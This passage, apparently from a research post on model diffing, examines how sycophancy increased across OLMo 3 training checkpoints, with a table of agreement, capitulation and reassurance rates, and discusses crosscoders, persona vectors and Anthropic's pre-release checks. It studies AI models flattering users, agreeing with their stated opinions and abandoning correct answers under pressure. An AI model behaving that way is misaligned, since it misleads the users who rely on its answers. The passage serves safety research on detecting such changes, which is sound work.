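A crosscoder might not have made the change obvious either. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a persona vector for sycophancy with their crosscoder's features, the closest match had a cosine similarity of only 0.38, where 1 means the same direction. Several features together made up the persona. An investigator reading the features one at a time might see flattery, enthusiasm and deference without recognising them as parts of the same problem.

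### Successive checkpoints of released models

Developers compare new models with their predecessors before release, often using ordinary evaluations. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* describes a shortened set of safety evaluations to check whether Claude Opus 4.1 behaved meaningfully differently from Claude Opus 4. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Anthropic also experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output. These tools can examine a single model, so using them doesn't necessarily involve comparing two checkpoints. The logit amplification used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did compare checkpoints, but it pointed to bluntness rather than sycophancy.

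The clearest measured increase in sycophancy between broadly trained checkpoints comes from open models. Yang and colleagues tested three model families whose developers had published a checkpoint after each stage of training. One was OLMo 3 7B, which Kumar and colleagues also tested by asking it for personal advice. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
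|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Affirms or spares the user in social situations | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Gives reassuring personal advice | 26.9 | 70.2 | 78.2 | 74.0 |

Agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points between the DPO checkpoint and the final model, a stage that used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. DPO had added only 2.2 points, although it is more often suspected of causing sycophancy because it learns from preferences. An investigator who compared only the checkpoints before and after DPO would have missed most of the increase.

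Some of the four measures also rose while others fell. In the last stage, the model became more likely to agree with opinions and to give in under pressure, but slightly less likely to affirm users in social situations or to reassure them. A single sycophancy score could hide this, and a single activation direction might too. Yang and colleagues extracted a sycophancy direction for OLMo 3 from pairs of multiple-choice answers. Subtracting it lowered the sycophancy of the model's written answers from 27.2 to 16.2 on a 100-point scale, but adding it raised the score only to 28.0. They used the direction to score training data, not to compare checkpoints.

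Researchers found the increase in OLMo 3's sycophancy with benchmarks for that trait, not with a diffing method. But the checkpoints are public, and they are a more realistic test of diffing methods than a model organism because the change came from ordinary training on many tasks. Researchers could run ADL, Diff Mining, a KL comparison and a judge on the checkpoints before and after the last training stage, first on general text and then on paired prompts. The general text would show whether any method finds the change without being set up to look for sycophancy, and the paired prompts would show whether a difference of differences recovers it.
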